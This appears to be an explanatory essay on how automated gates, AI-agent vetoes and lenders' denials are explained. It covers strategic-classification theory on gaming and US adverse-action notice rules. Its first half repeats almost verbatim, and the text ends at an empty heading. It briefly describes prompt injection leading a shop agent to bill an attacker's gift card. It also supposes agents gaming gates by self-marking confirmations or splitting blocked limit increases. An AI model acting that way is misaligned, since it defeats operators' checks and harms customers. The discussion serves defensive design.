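# Explaining refusals and vetoes to the people affected by them

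## What a gate does, whom it affects and what an explanation can contain

Businesses leave many decisions to software. A lender's system turns down a loan application, an online platform's filter removes a post, and a security layer stops an AI agent halfway through a job. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, running commands or changing accounts. A gate is an automated check that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. A veto, or block, is a gate's decision to stop an action that a person or a model has proposed.

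Someone then has to decide how much to say about the veto. A reason can help the person or model that receives it meet the rule next time, but it can also help them game the rule, which means changing what the rule measures without serving its purpose. Security researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Kapadia and Sampemane (2004), in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, studied computer systems whose permissions depended on conditions such as the time of day or room temperature. Users needed to know how they could get access, but too much detail would expose a confidential security policy. They proposed a second policy that governs what the system may disclose about the first.

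### Gates, vetoes and refusals

An agent's model acts on the outside world through other software. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, and the software carries it out. The gate sits between the model and that software. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains this placement by saying that nobody should rely on a model to enforce its own limits, because it can invent a harmful action or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. Without a gate, a retailer's service agent might pay a refund above the authorised amount, or look up one customer's data while serving another.

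*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a gate that receives the caller's identity and role, the tool, the values, any destination and some counts of recent calls. The gate then evaluates every rule set for that role by the operator (the business or administrator that runs the system). It marks each rule as pass, fail or not applicable, and writes a record before it answers. A gate like this therefore has the full list of failed rules when it blocks a call, and how much of that list anyone else sees is a separate choice.

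*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of rule. Permits place an action in an authorised class, requirements add a condition, and forbids rule an action out. The gate allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and the evaluation runs without an error. Because of the last condition, a missing or garbled record is enough to cause a veto, even if the action broke no rule. Other gates can escalate a call as well as allow or deny it, as the one in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) does.

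Some gates are models themselves. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent in which one model plans each step and another, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes steps that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed step and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions directly. Parker concedes that this also gives the critic less context for its decisions.

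A refusal is a model's own decision not to do what someone asked. OpenAI (2025), for instance, wants its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. A model that refuses can at least offer its own account of why. In a veto, a gate blocks an action that the model had proposed, under a rule that the model may never have seen, so the model can only relay the gate's message to the customer or guess at the reason.

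Product vocabulary blurs the difference between a refusal and a veto. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use the Claude models, uses the label "refusal" for a response that a separate classifier has cut off. When the model itself declines, the reply arrives as ordinary text without that label. A developer who counts the labels therefore counts vetoes and misses the model's own refusals.

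At a minimum, a gate returns a bare denial, a message that the action was stopped, with no reason. It may instead return feedback, which gives the model the reason for the veto and sometimes a hint on what to do next. If the agent then meets the missing requirement and the action goes through, this is called a recovery. AWS's gate also restricts agents without a veto, by removing from the agent's list of tools any action that the policy would always deny. The model then never proposes the action, so no one receives a message about it.

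### A blocked card limit

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI agent to raise a credit card limit from $3,000 to $5,000. The agent finds the account and submits the change. A gate blocks it, so the limit stays at $3,000.

Quite different causes could lie behind this. Sankar and colleagues sort the calls that their gate stops into five categories, and each has a plausible version at the bank:

- The agent filled in a field wrongly.
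- The account is in a state that does not allow the change, perhaps because the card is frozen.
- An earlier step is missing, such as reading the customer's file before altering it.
- The agent lacks authority, or the customer never confirmed the new figure.
- The bank does not let agents raise limits at all, whatever the customer has confirmed.

None of these has to involve a judgement about the customer's finances, though a rule could encode one. US lenders must give reasons when they deny credit, so it matters which of these happened.

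The customer cannot tell whether the bank assessed them, whether it used a wrong figure, or whether the same request by telephone would succeed. They may not even know that a gate exists, and may think the agent itself was unwilling. What they are told depends largely on the model, because some gates send their denials only to the model. *Sapien* (2026) describes one that returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct itself, on the view that sending every block to the user would make the user do the enforcing.

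The operator, here the bank, has the reverse problem. Operators often are not following the conversation in real time, as Askell and Carlsmith note in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Staff at the bank may find the veto in a log the next morning. The entry can include the rule that failed, but not what the agent then told the customer or whether the blocked change was bad. Sometimes there is no entry. Shaw found that a fault in one of the four places where his system intercepts calls kept any call containing a whole number of 2<sup>53</sup> or more from reaching the decision software. When the system was set to refuse if in doubt, it stopped these calls without recording a decision.

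The model has only the call it wrote and whatever text came back. After a bare denial, it cannot tell whether it filled in a field badly, which it could fix, or lacked authority, which it could not. This matters in practice because the right response differs. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) treats a permission denial as an error that the agent cannot fix, so it should stop calling the tool and tell the user. Sankar and colleagues also count a missing customer confirmation as a failure of authorisation, but there the agent can simply ask the customer and submit the call again. Both responses are sensible for the cases they address, but a bare denial could come from either case.

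### Four jobs for an explanation

The bank's explanation should depend on what the recipient wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that an explanation could help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. It also acknowledged that companies have an interest in withholding details, one reason being their worry that people will game the system. For gates, it is useful to distinguish four uses of an explanation: correcting an error, contesting the decision, complying next time, and auditing the gate.

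Correcting an error means fixing a faulty request so that the same action can proceed. In the card case, the model usually does this, in seconds, although a customer who mistyped an income figure could also do it.

A person who contests a decision assumes the opposite, that the request was fine and the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. For them, the information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove that the decision should be overturned. The relationship is adversarial. The institution may prefer that nobody finds the mistake, and if several explanations are true, it may pick the one that suits it.

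Recourse is a change that a refused person can make in order to be accepted next time. Advice about recourse assumes that the decision was sound. Huang and Grote argue that one good explanation cannot support both recourse and a challenge to the decision, and I see no easy answer to their argument.

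## What a gate does, whom it affects and what an explanation can contain

A gate is an automated check that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. A veto, or block, is a gate's decision to stop an action that a person or a model has proposed. Businesses leave many decisions to gates. For example, a lender's system turns down a loan application, a platform's filter removes a post, or a security layer stops an AI agent halfway through a job. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by sending email, running commands or changing accounts.

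Someone then has to decide how much to say about the veto. A reason can help the person or model that receives it meet the rule next time, but it can also help them game the rule, which means changing what it measures without serving its purpose. Security researchers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) examines computer systems whose permissions could depend on the time of day or the temperature of a room. Users needed to know how to get access, but too much detail would expose a confidential security policy. The paper proposes a second policy that governs what the system may disclose about the first.

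### Gates, vetoes and refusals

An agent's model can act on the outside world only by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, which other software then carries out. The gate sits between the model and that software. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that the gate is placed there because nobody should rely on a model to enforce its own limits, since it can invent a harmful action or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads. Without the gate, a retailer's service agent might pay a refund above the authorised amount, or look up one customer's data while serving another.

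*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a gate that receives the caller's identity and role, the tool, the values, the destination if there is one, and some counts of recent calls. The gate then evaluates every rule that the operator (the business or administrator that runs the system) has set for that role. Each rule comes out as pass, fail or not applicable, and the gate writes a record before it answers. A gate of this design therefore has the full list of failed rules when it blocks a call, but how much of that list anyone else sees is a separate choice.

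*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of rule: permits place an action in an authorised class, requirements add a condition, and forbids rule an action out. Its gate allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and the evaluation runs without an error. A missing or garbled record is enough to cause a veto, so a veto does not always mean that the action broke a rule. Other gates, such as the one in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), can escalate a call as well as allow or deny it.

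Some gates are models themselves. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a browser agent in which one model plans each step and another, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes steps that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed step, not unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. Parker concedes that this also leaves the critic with less context to judge by.

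A refusal is a model's own decision not to do what someone asked. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe alternative answer. A model that refuses can at least offer its own account of why. When a gate vetoes an action, however, the model had proposed to go ahead, and the reason lies in a rule that may never have appeared in its instructions. The model can then only relay the gate's message to the customer or guess at the reason.

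Product terms can blur the distinction between refusals and vetoes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, uses the label "refusal" for a response that a separate classifier has cut off. When the model itself declines, the reply arrives as ordinary text, so a developer who counts the labels will count vetoes and miss the model's own refusals.

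A bare denial is the least informative message a gate can return. It reports that the action did not go ahead but gives no reason. Feedback gives the model the reason for a veto, and sometimes a hint on what to do next. If the agent then meets the missing requirement and the action goes through, that is a recovery. A gate can also restrict an agent without a veto. AWS's gate, for example, removes from the agent's list of tools any action that the policy would always deny, so the model never proposes it and nobody receives a message.

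### A blocked card limit

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI agent to raise a credit card limit from $3,000 to $5,000. The agent finds the account and submits the change. A gate blocks it, and the limit stays at $3,000.

Quite different causes could lie behind this. Sankar and colleagues sort the calls that their gate stops into five categories, and each has a plausible version at the bank:

- The agent filled in a field wrongly.
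- The account is in a state that does not allow the change, perhaps because the card is frozen.
- An earlier step is missing, such as reading the customer's file before altering it.
- The agent lacks authority, or the customer never confirmed the new figure.
- The bank does not let agents raise limits at all, whatever the customer has confirmed.

None of these has to involve a judgement about the customer's finances, though a rule could encode one. US lenders must give reasons when they deny credit, so it matters which of these has happened.

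The customer cannot tell whether the bank assessed them, whether it used a wrong figure, or whether the same request by telephone would succeed. They may not know that a gate exists, and could mistake the block for the agent's own refusal. Some gates send their denials only to the model, so what the customer hears depends largely on the model. *Sapien* (2026) describes a gate that returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct itself, on the view that sending blocked calls to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto the user.

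The operator, here the bank, may not see a veto when it happens. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, notes that operators often are not following the conversation in real time. Staff at the bank may find the veto in a log the next morning. The entry can name the rule that failed, but it will not show what the agent then told the customer, or whether the rule stopped a bad change or a good one. Sometimes there is no entry. Shaw found that, because of a fault at one of the four points where the system under test intercepts calls, a call containing a whole number of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more never reached the decision software. In sessions set to refuse when no decision is available, the system stopped these calls without recording a decision, so an operator had nothing to look up.

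The model has only the call it wrote and whatever text came back. If that text is a bare denial, the agent can't tell whether it filled in a field badly, which it could fix, or lacked authority, which it could not. The right response depends on the cause. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) treats a permission denial as an error that the agent cannot fix, so it should stop calling the tool and tell the user. Sankar and colleagues also count a missing customer confirmation as a failure of authorisation, but in that case the agent can ask the customer and submit the call again. Both responses are sensible for the cases they describe, but a bare denial could come from either case.

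### Four jobs for an explanation

The bank's explanation should depend on what the recipient wants to do with it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that an explanation could help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. They also acknowledged that companies have an interest in withholding details, partly because they worry that people will game the system. An explanation of a veto can help someone correct an error, contest the decision, comply next time, or audit the gate.

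Correcting an error means fixing a faulty request so that the same action can proceed. In the card case, this is mostly the model's task, although a customer who mistyped an income figure could also do it.

Contesting a decision starts from the opposite assumption, that the request was fine and the decision was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require the information to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but not to prove that the decision should be overturned. The relationship is adversarial, because the institution may prefer that nobody finds the mistake and may choose whichever of several true explanations suits it.

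Recourse is a change that a refused person can make in order to be accepted next time, and advice about it assumes that the decision was sound. Huang and Grote argue that a single good explanation won't support both recourse and a challenge to the decision, because the two need different facts. Recourse concerns things a person can change, such as work experience. A challenge on grounds of discrimination concerns things the decision should never have depended on, such as race or age, and people mostly cannot change those. Checking for discrimination is also laborious, because features have to be tested in combination. A rejected job applicant might have been accepted as a white man, but still rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different. The number of combinations to test rises from three for two suspect features to 1,023 for ten.

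An audit examines the gate as a whole. Huang and Grote say the institution and its experts must show in an audit that the system is reliable and fair across everyone it affects, whereas in a challenge the burden falls on the person turned down. An auditor at the bank would want records of many vetoes, including those no customer complained about. Customers should not see some of this material. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), which sorts the parties involved in a machine learning system by role, suggests giving each role its own level of access, because an explanation that compares one person with similar cases can reveal other people's data.

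### From a bare denial to a suggested next step

Explanations also differ in how much they contain, and an example from Sankar and colleagues shows the whole range. In it, a shop's agent, misled by planted instructions, tries to bill the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

| Level of detail | What it adds | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | The fact of the block | The exchange did not go through |
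| Rule cited | The rule that failed | The customer must confirm this exact exchange |
| Facts relied on | The evidence behind the verdict | No confirmation is on record, and the card is not on the customer's account |
| Change that would alter the outcome | A version that would pass | The same exchange, with a confirmation and a payment method from the account |
| Suggested next step | What to do now | Ask the customer to confirm |

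The facts behind a refusal matter most to someone who suspects a mistake. A bank customer who is told only that a rule about income applied cannot tell that the bank has last year's salary on file.

A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues call it, describes a change that would alter the outcome. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To produce such an explanation, one changes a few values, ideally as little as possible, keeps every other variable fixed, and reports a set of values that flips the result. This doesn't require explaining how the model works internally. For a gate with explicit rules, software can sometimes compute the change and prove that it works. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, LEANGUARD's search can reduce a blocked payment of 70 to an allowed 40, provided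 the task permits a smaller amount.

Huang and Grote, drawing on earlier work, point out that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how to bring that about, and that it often ignores how one feature affects another, as income affects savings. An explanation can also suggest a next step, but the suggestion may be less well supported than the rest of the explanation. In LEANGUARD, the formal policy determines the failed rules and the evidence, but no proof covers the plain-language hint.

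A refusal can also be made more helpful without disclosing more. The bank's agent could tell the customer to telephone a branch without revealing any rule. Askell and Carlsmith ask for a similar minimum, that the model tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. They let the model withhold its reasons for its own refusals, as long as it is open about not helping.

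### Three ways a veto can teach a model

A customer who learns why the bank blocked an increase may remember the reason next year. For a model, "learning" can mean adapting through the text in its context, through stored memory, or through changes to its parameters, all of which *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes.

The simplest form of feedback is text added to the current task. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a loop in which software appends the result of a failed call to the conversation, and the model receives the whole history at its next turn. If the message contains a reason, the model can use it straight away. Designers can also use the message to end an attempt. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent may resubmit a flagged call that it judges correct, but after a second flag the feedback directs it to answer the user instead. None of this alters the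 model, so an agent that recovers after feedback has shown only that it can use a message. Once the bank customer closes the chat, the next conversation starts without that feedback.

Notes kept between tasks last longer. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) studies agents whose models stay frozen while the software around them stores lessons for later tasks. After the blocked increase, such an agent might note that it must get the customer's confirmation first, or it might note that increases of $2,000 fail and try two of $1,000. A wrong note can do lasting damage because the agent may retrieve it repeatedly, though an operator can read the note and delete it. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents which kept accumulating experience without consolidating it could end up performing worse than agents with no memory.

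That is much harder with changes to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A lesson stored in the weights needs no note or message, and it can affect every customer the updated model serves. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a method for moving an agent's experience from external memory into its weights. Before the method authorises removing the stored memory, it compares the updated model without that memory to the original model with it.

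## Theory: when knowing the reason improves conduct and when it invites gaming

Someone who learns why a lender turned them down can become a better borrower or just look like one. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies which they will choose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory its standard form. It opens with the finding that children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. The number of books could therefore help a school predict which applicants will do well, but once parents know that it counts, they can buy books that nobody reads.

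### The applicant's choice

In the model, an institution publishes a rule f, which equals 1 for people it accepts and 0 for people it rejects. A person starts with features x, the facts that the rule takes into account, and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth B to them, they choose the x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

B · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) also includes a separate term for the benefit of acceptance. Hardt and colleagues fix this benefit at 2 by scoring a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as 1. Either way, people who already pass change nothing. Everyone else looks for the least burdensome change that would get them accepted, and makes it only if the burden is smaller than the benefit.

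Suppose a lender adds an applicant's number of on-time payments to their number of accounts and accepts anyone who scores at least 10. An extra payment costs the applicant 2 and an extra account costs 1. Paying on time makes people more reliable borrowers, but opening accounts does not. One applicant has five payments and three accounts, for a score of 8, and the loan is worth 5 to them. The lender truthfully tells the applicant that they scored 8 and needed 10.

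| Way to reach 10 | Cost | Gain left over | More reliable borrower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more accounts | 2 | 3 | No |
| One account, one payment | 3 | 2 | Somewhat |
| Two more payments | 4 | 1 | Yes |

The lender's explanation was accurate. The applicant opens two accounts in response, and the lender approves the same borrower it had turned down, though nothing else about them has changed.

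If the lender counts only payments and asks for seven, the same applicant has to make two more payments, at a cost of 4. The loan is still worth it, so the applicant really improves. But if the loan were worth only 3 to them, they would game the original rule and give up under the new one.

The lender can still count accounts if it gives payments more than twice the weight, because a payment costs twice as much as an account. If each payment counts for three points and the pass mark is 24, the applicant has 18 points and needs six more. Two payments would provide them at a total cost of 4, while six accounts would cost 6.

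Hardt and colleagues instead looked for rules that stay accurate even after people have gamed them. The lender, for example, could keep the original formula and raise the pass mark to 14. If the loan is worth 5 to everyone, people will open as many as four accounts to get it, so those who started at 10 or more will pass. Those who started at 9 would need five accounts and won't bother. The lender now accepts the people it wanted, but someone who started at 10 has to open four useless accounts first. Milli, Miller and colleagues proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this trade-off is general. They define social burden as how much qualified people must give up to be accepted, and show that it rises whenever an institution gains by hardening its rule against gaming.

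### Gaming or improvement

The example took for granted that payments make a borrower more reliable and accounts don't. In practice, an institution may not know this. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement by its effect on Y, the thing the institution really cares about, such as repayment:

I(f) = average Y after people respond to rule f − average Y before

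They say that the rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case a candidate who hears about the rule and contributes more will gain skill. Or good engineers may just like to contribute, and extra contributions teach them nothing. The company would see a correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

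Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as working out what causes what. So an operator that has only correlations can't tell in advance whether disclosing its rule will encourage improvement. Checking whether each factor in the rule causes the desired outcome isn't enough either. If studying is the easiest way to raise an exam mark, a rule that uses only the mark still encourages people to learn, even though the mark does not cause knowledge.

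Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can induce the effort an institution wants. In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both marks, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark only and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Matching one unit of studying would take 4/3 units of other effort, split equally between cheating and copying. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that studying is the student's best choice, even though cheating and copying each raise a single mark faster. If cheating and copying each added 5, a student could match a unit of studying with 4/5 of a unit, and no grading scheme could make them study.

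The same condition applies in general. An institution can encourage a kind of effort only if people cannot do at least as well on every measure with a mix of other efforts that takes less effort overall. When this condition holds, a simple weighted sum of the measures is enough. The institution must also know how each kind of effort affects each measure, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that it does.

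On-time payments meet the condition in the lender's example because only paying on time raises the payment count. If a service began adding fake payments to people's files for 1 each, no choice of weights would help, and the lender would have to verify the payments. The bank's gate for AI agents can have the same weakness. If it checks only whether the agent has marked a request as confirmed, an agent that learns the reason for a veto can either ask the customer or just mark the request. The agent would have to ask if the gate instead took the confirmation from the customer's own click. I think the bank would do better to start with this check than with the wording of its denials, because a reason can reveal a shortcut only if the rule allows one.

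*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that gaming is often easier than honest effort, and that institutions then generally cannot bring about improvement without outside help such as subsidies. The classroom is an exception only because studying raises two marks at once. The paper proposes a series of levels that people can move up or down over time. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) also studies repeated decisions, using a sequence of rules designed to encourage improvement. In its simulations, people who never gamed did better than people who mixed gaming and improvement at random.

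*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models gaming as an attempt that can fail. Some people still choose it over a more difficult improvement that would certainly get them accepted. Moving the acceptance threshold changes who makes this choice, but the overall pattern of responses depends on how difficult gaming and improvement are and how well they work. When improvement is difficult enough, everyone who responds at all chooses gaming. A lender in that position would do better to make improvement easier, or gaming less likely to succeed, than to keep adjusting its threshold.

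An institution can also design its rule to account for the possibility that people will improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) tested this on five datasets. In all five, among the people who responded, a larger share truly improved than under a standard classifier, although fewer people responded in four of them. If the institution can't learn how people's changes affect the outcome, the paper advises assuming that they are gaming.

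### The smallest change that would alter the decision

To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues search for a set of features x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed features and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalises any x′ that misses the target, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The last term, d(x, x′), keeps the change small by penalising distance from the person's real features.

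The explanation depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. They tried several distances on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. For a student with a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance test score of 18.3, they asked what would have earned an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance mainly changed the grade average, raising it to an impossible 8.4. Their preferred distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the test score to 34.9.

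Wachter and colleagues defend holding the other features fixed when people are checking their records for mistakes, because an error in one entry need not affect the others. This practice is harder to defend when people use the explanation as advice. The method also cannot show that a model is free of discrimination. An explanation describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended, so race may have been relevant even if the explanation never mentions it.

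The main gaming risk is that the "smallest" change can mean the easiest one. If the lender measures distance by how hard each change is for the applicant, the formula finds the same change that a strategic applicant would look for, which is to open two accounts. US law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give the factors that weighed most in a denial, which are not necessarily the easiest to change.

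A lender could instead choose which true explanation to give. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, propose giving each person whichever explanation most benefits the institution, among those the person would be willing to follow. The lender would truthfully tell the applicant that two more payments would be enough, and making them would still be worthwhile at a cost of 4. In tests with real lending and credit card data, their method served the institution better than several alternatives.

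The proposal works only if applicants see just their own explanation and know nothing else about the policy, as Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume. They also assume that people with the same features are equally likely to repay whether or not they changed those features to get the loan, which leaves gaming out of the model. They limit how many different explanations the institution gives out, because someone posing as many different applicants could otherwise piece together the whole policy. I think the approach is reasonable for advising people on what to do next, but less suitable for someone who wants to contest a decision.

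### What bare denials reveal

A lender that withholds its reasons to prevent gaming still reveals something about its rule with each denial. Suppose it approves any loan up to a secret limit, which could be any of 1,000 amounts from £100 to £100,000. An applicant asks for £50,000, then tries £25,000 if refused or £75,000 if approved. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining amounts, so the applicant can find the limit in about ten tries. A rule with five separate limits would take about fifty tries, if the applicant starts from a request that passes and varies one item at a time.

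Hardt and colleagues argued that secrecy is not a robust defence, both for this reason and because rules leak. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works; the lender's honest customers may be the last to learn the rules.

The ten-step search depends on a fixed limit, consistent answers and free attempts. Secrecy protects much more when tries are few, because about 125 of the 1,000 amounts are still possible after three answers. It also helps when tries are costly. If each application costs 1 and the loan is worth 5, ten applications cost twice what the applicant stands to gain. Applicants can get around these barriers by sharing what they learn. A gate that lets an agent retry any number of times gets little of this protection, because software can send ten requests in seconds. Experiments are needed to show whether agents search this way.

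Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the value of secrecy in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income, or some other trait. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the rule the app used to guess. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the informed participants received a payment formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every ten calls, and sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn.

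People with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who did not know this tended to do the opposite when they tried to look rich, though the estimates are noisy. Those who knew the rule changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. Averaged over the traits, disclosure raised an ordinary rule's prediction error by 23%, from $4.00 to $4.93.

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a rule that gave less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, such as sending texts. When they disclosed this rule, its error was $4.31, about 8% above that of the ordinary rule when kept secret. Most of the increase in error from disclosure therefore came from the design of the ordinary rule. The experiment provides little evidence about improvement, since making more phone calls doesn't make anyone rich. Participants also had little chance to work out a hidden rule by trial and error,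 so the 23% is closer to the benefit of secrecy when people have few tries.

### What secrecy costs, and partial disclosure

Secrecy can also make decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a published one, when both are designed to withstand gaming. It gives a condition under which this price is above zero, meaning that the institution makes fewer errors if it publishes the rule. For example, the lender with a pass mark of 14 set it that high because it expected qualified people to open four accounts. If it then hides the rule, an applicant who starts at 10 doesn't know to open them, and the lender turns away someone it wanted to accept.

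People who can't see the current rule may also respond to old ones, as when students prepare for last year's admission cutoff. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the institution's mistakes, by a factor that in some settings depends on how long people remember old rules. If each rule gets 90% as much weight as the one after it, the factor is about ten. An ordinary lender may see a much smaller increase. Publishing the rule doesn't guarantee that people will respond to it correctly either. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who know the rule but misjudge it because of behavioural biases.

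An institution can truthfully disclose part of its rule rather than all or none of it. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, study institutions that announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, a lender might say only that it ignores collateral. In one of their examples, an unqualified person would have to spend three-quarters of what acceptance is worth to look like a qualified one. They will do so if they know the exact rule, but not if the announcement leaves them only an even chance of success, while the qualified person passes without changing anything.

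*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses a more cautious model of behaviour, in which people change only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list. It too finds that decisions are generally most accurate with an intermediate amount of disclosure. For any given rule, a longer list can only make it harder to be sure of passing, even for qualified people. Keeping only the pass mark vague has a limited effect, whereas uncertainty about how much each factor counts gives the institution more influence over how people respond. US lenders have less freedom to be vague about the factors, because the law requires them to name the main ones when they deny credit.

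## Law: what lenders must tell people they turn down

A US lender that denies credit or worsens its terms must send the customer an adverse action notice. The notice must include the principal reasons, which are the specific factors that weighed most in the decision, or instructions for getting them. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976.

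The Senate committee behind the 1976 change expected that making lenders explain refusals would make it harder for them to discriminate, show applicants where their credit fell short, and let anyone refused because of a wrong record have it corrected. Huang and Grote point out that recourse and a challenge need different facts. This is a difficulty for the plan, because the same short list has to serve both people who accept the decision and people who doubt it.

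### When the duty applies

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers. If the applicant has left out something the lender needs, the lender can ask for it or deny the application as incomplete. But a lender that already had enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason.

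The lender can put its reasons in the notice, or it can tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained in an earlier rule. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply, but an applicant who doesn't ask learns little more than that the application was denied.

The duty covers decisions by loan officers as well as by software. It also covers business credit, though for larger businesses the lender need only reply within a reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable. If someone applies to several lenders through an intermediary, one notice can cover them all. If that notice gives reasons, it must make clear which reasons each lender relied on.

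In the earlier card example, refusing to raise the limit is adverse action under Regulation B if the customer applied for the increase. If a gate blocked the request because of the customer's income, the bank would have to give the customer notice. If the customer had only failed to confirm that income, the bank could treat the request as incomplete and ask for the confirmation.

The hardest case is a bank that doesn't let agents raise limits. A request counts as an application only if it follows the lender's own procedures, so the bank could argue that the customer never applied. That argument would be weaker if the agent had discussed the customer's finances. In an example from the CFPB's commentary, a lender denies an application when it tells someone who is only enquiring that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. The commentary doesn't mention AI agents, but by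 the same logic, an agent that looks at a customer's file and says the bank would refuse may trigger the duty to send a notice.

### What the notice contains

The notice must be in writing. It must state what the lender did, give the lender's name and address, summarise the ban on discrimination and name the federal agency that enforces it. The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, a lender may not say only that applicants failed to achieve a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

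A statement that the applicant's score was too low may be true, but it repeats the refusal in other words. An applicant who learns that they scored 164 when they needed 200 can't tell whether the lender counted someone else's missed payment. If the lender gives "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason, the applicant at least knows which part of their record to check.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender relies on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and say that the agency did not make the decision. It must also tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries was one of them.

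The CFPB warns lenders not to confuse these key factors with the principal reasons for a denial. The key factors explain the credit agency's score, but the lender may have turned the applicant down for something else, such as their income. If the lender refused because the applicant's credit report showed unpaid debts, it must give the unpaid debts as the reason, not just say that a credit report contributed to the decision.

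### From points to reasons

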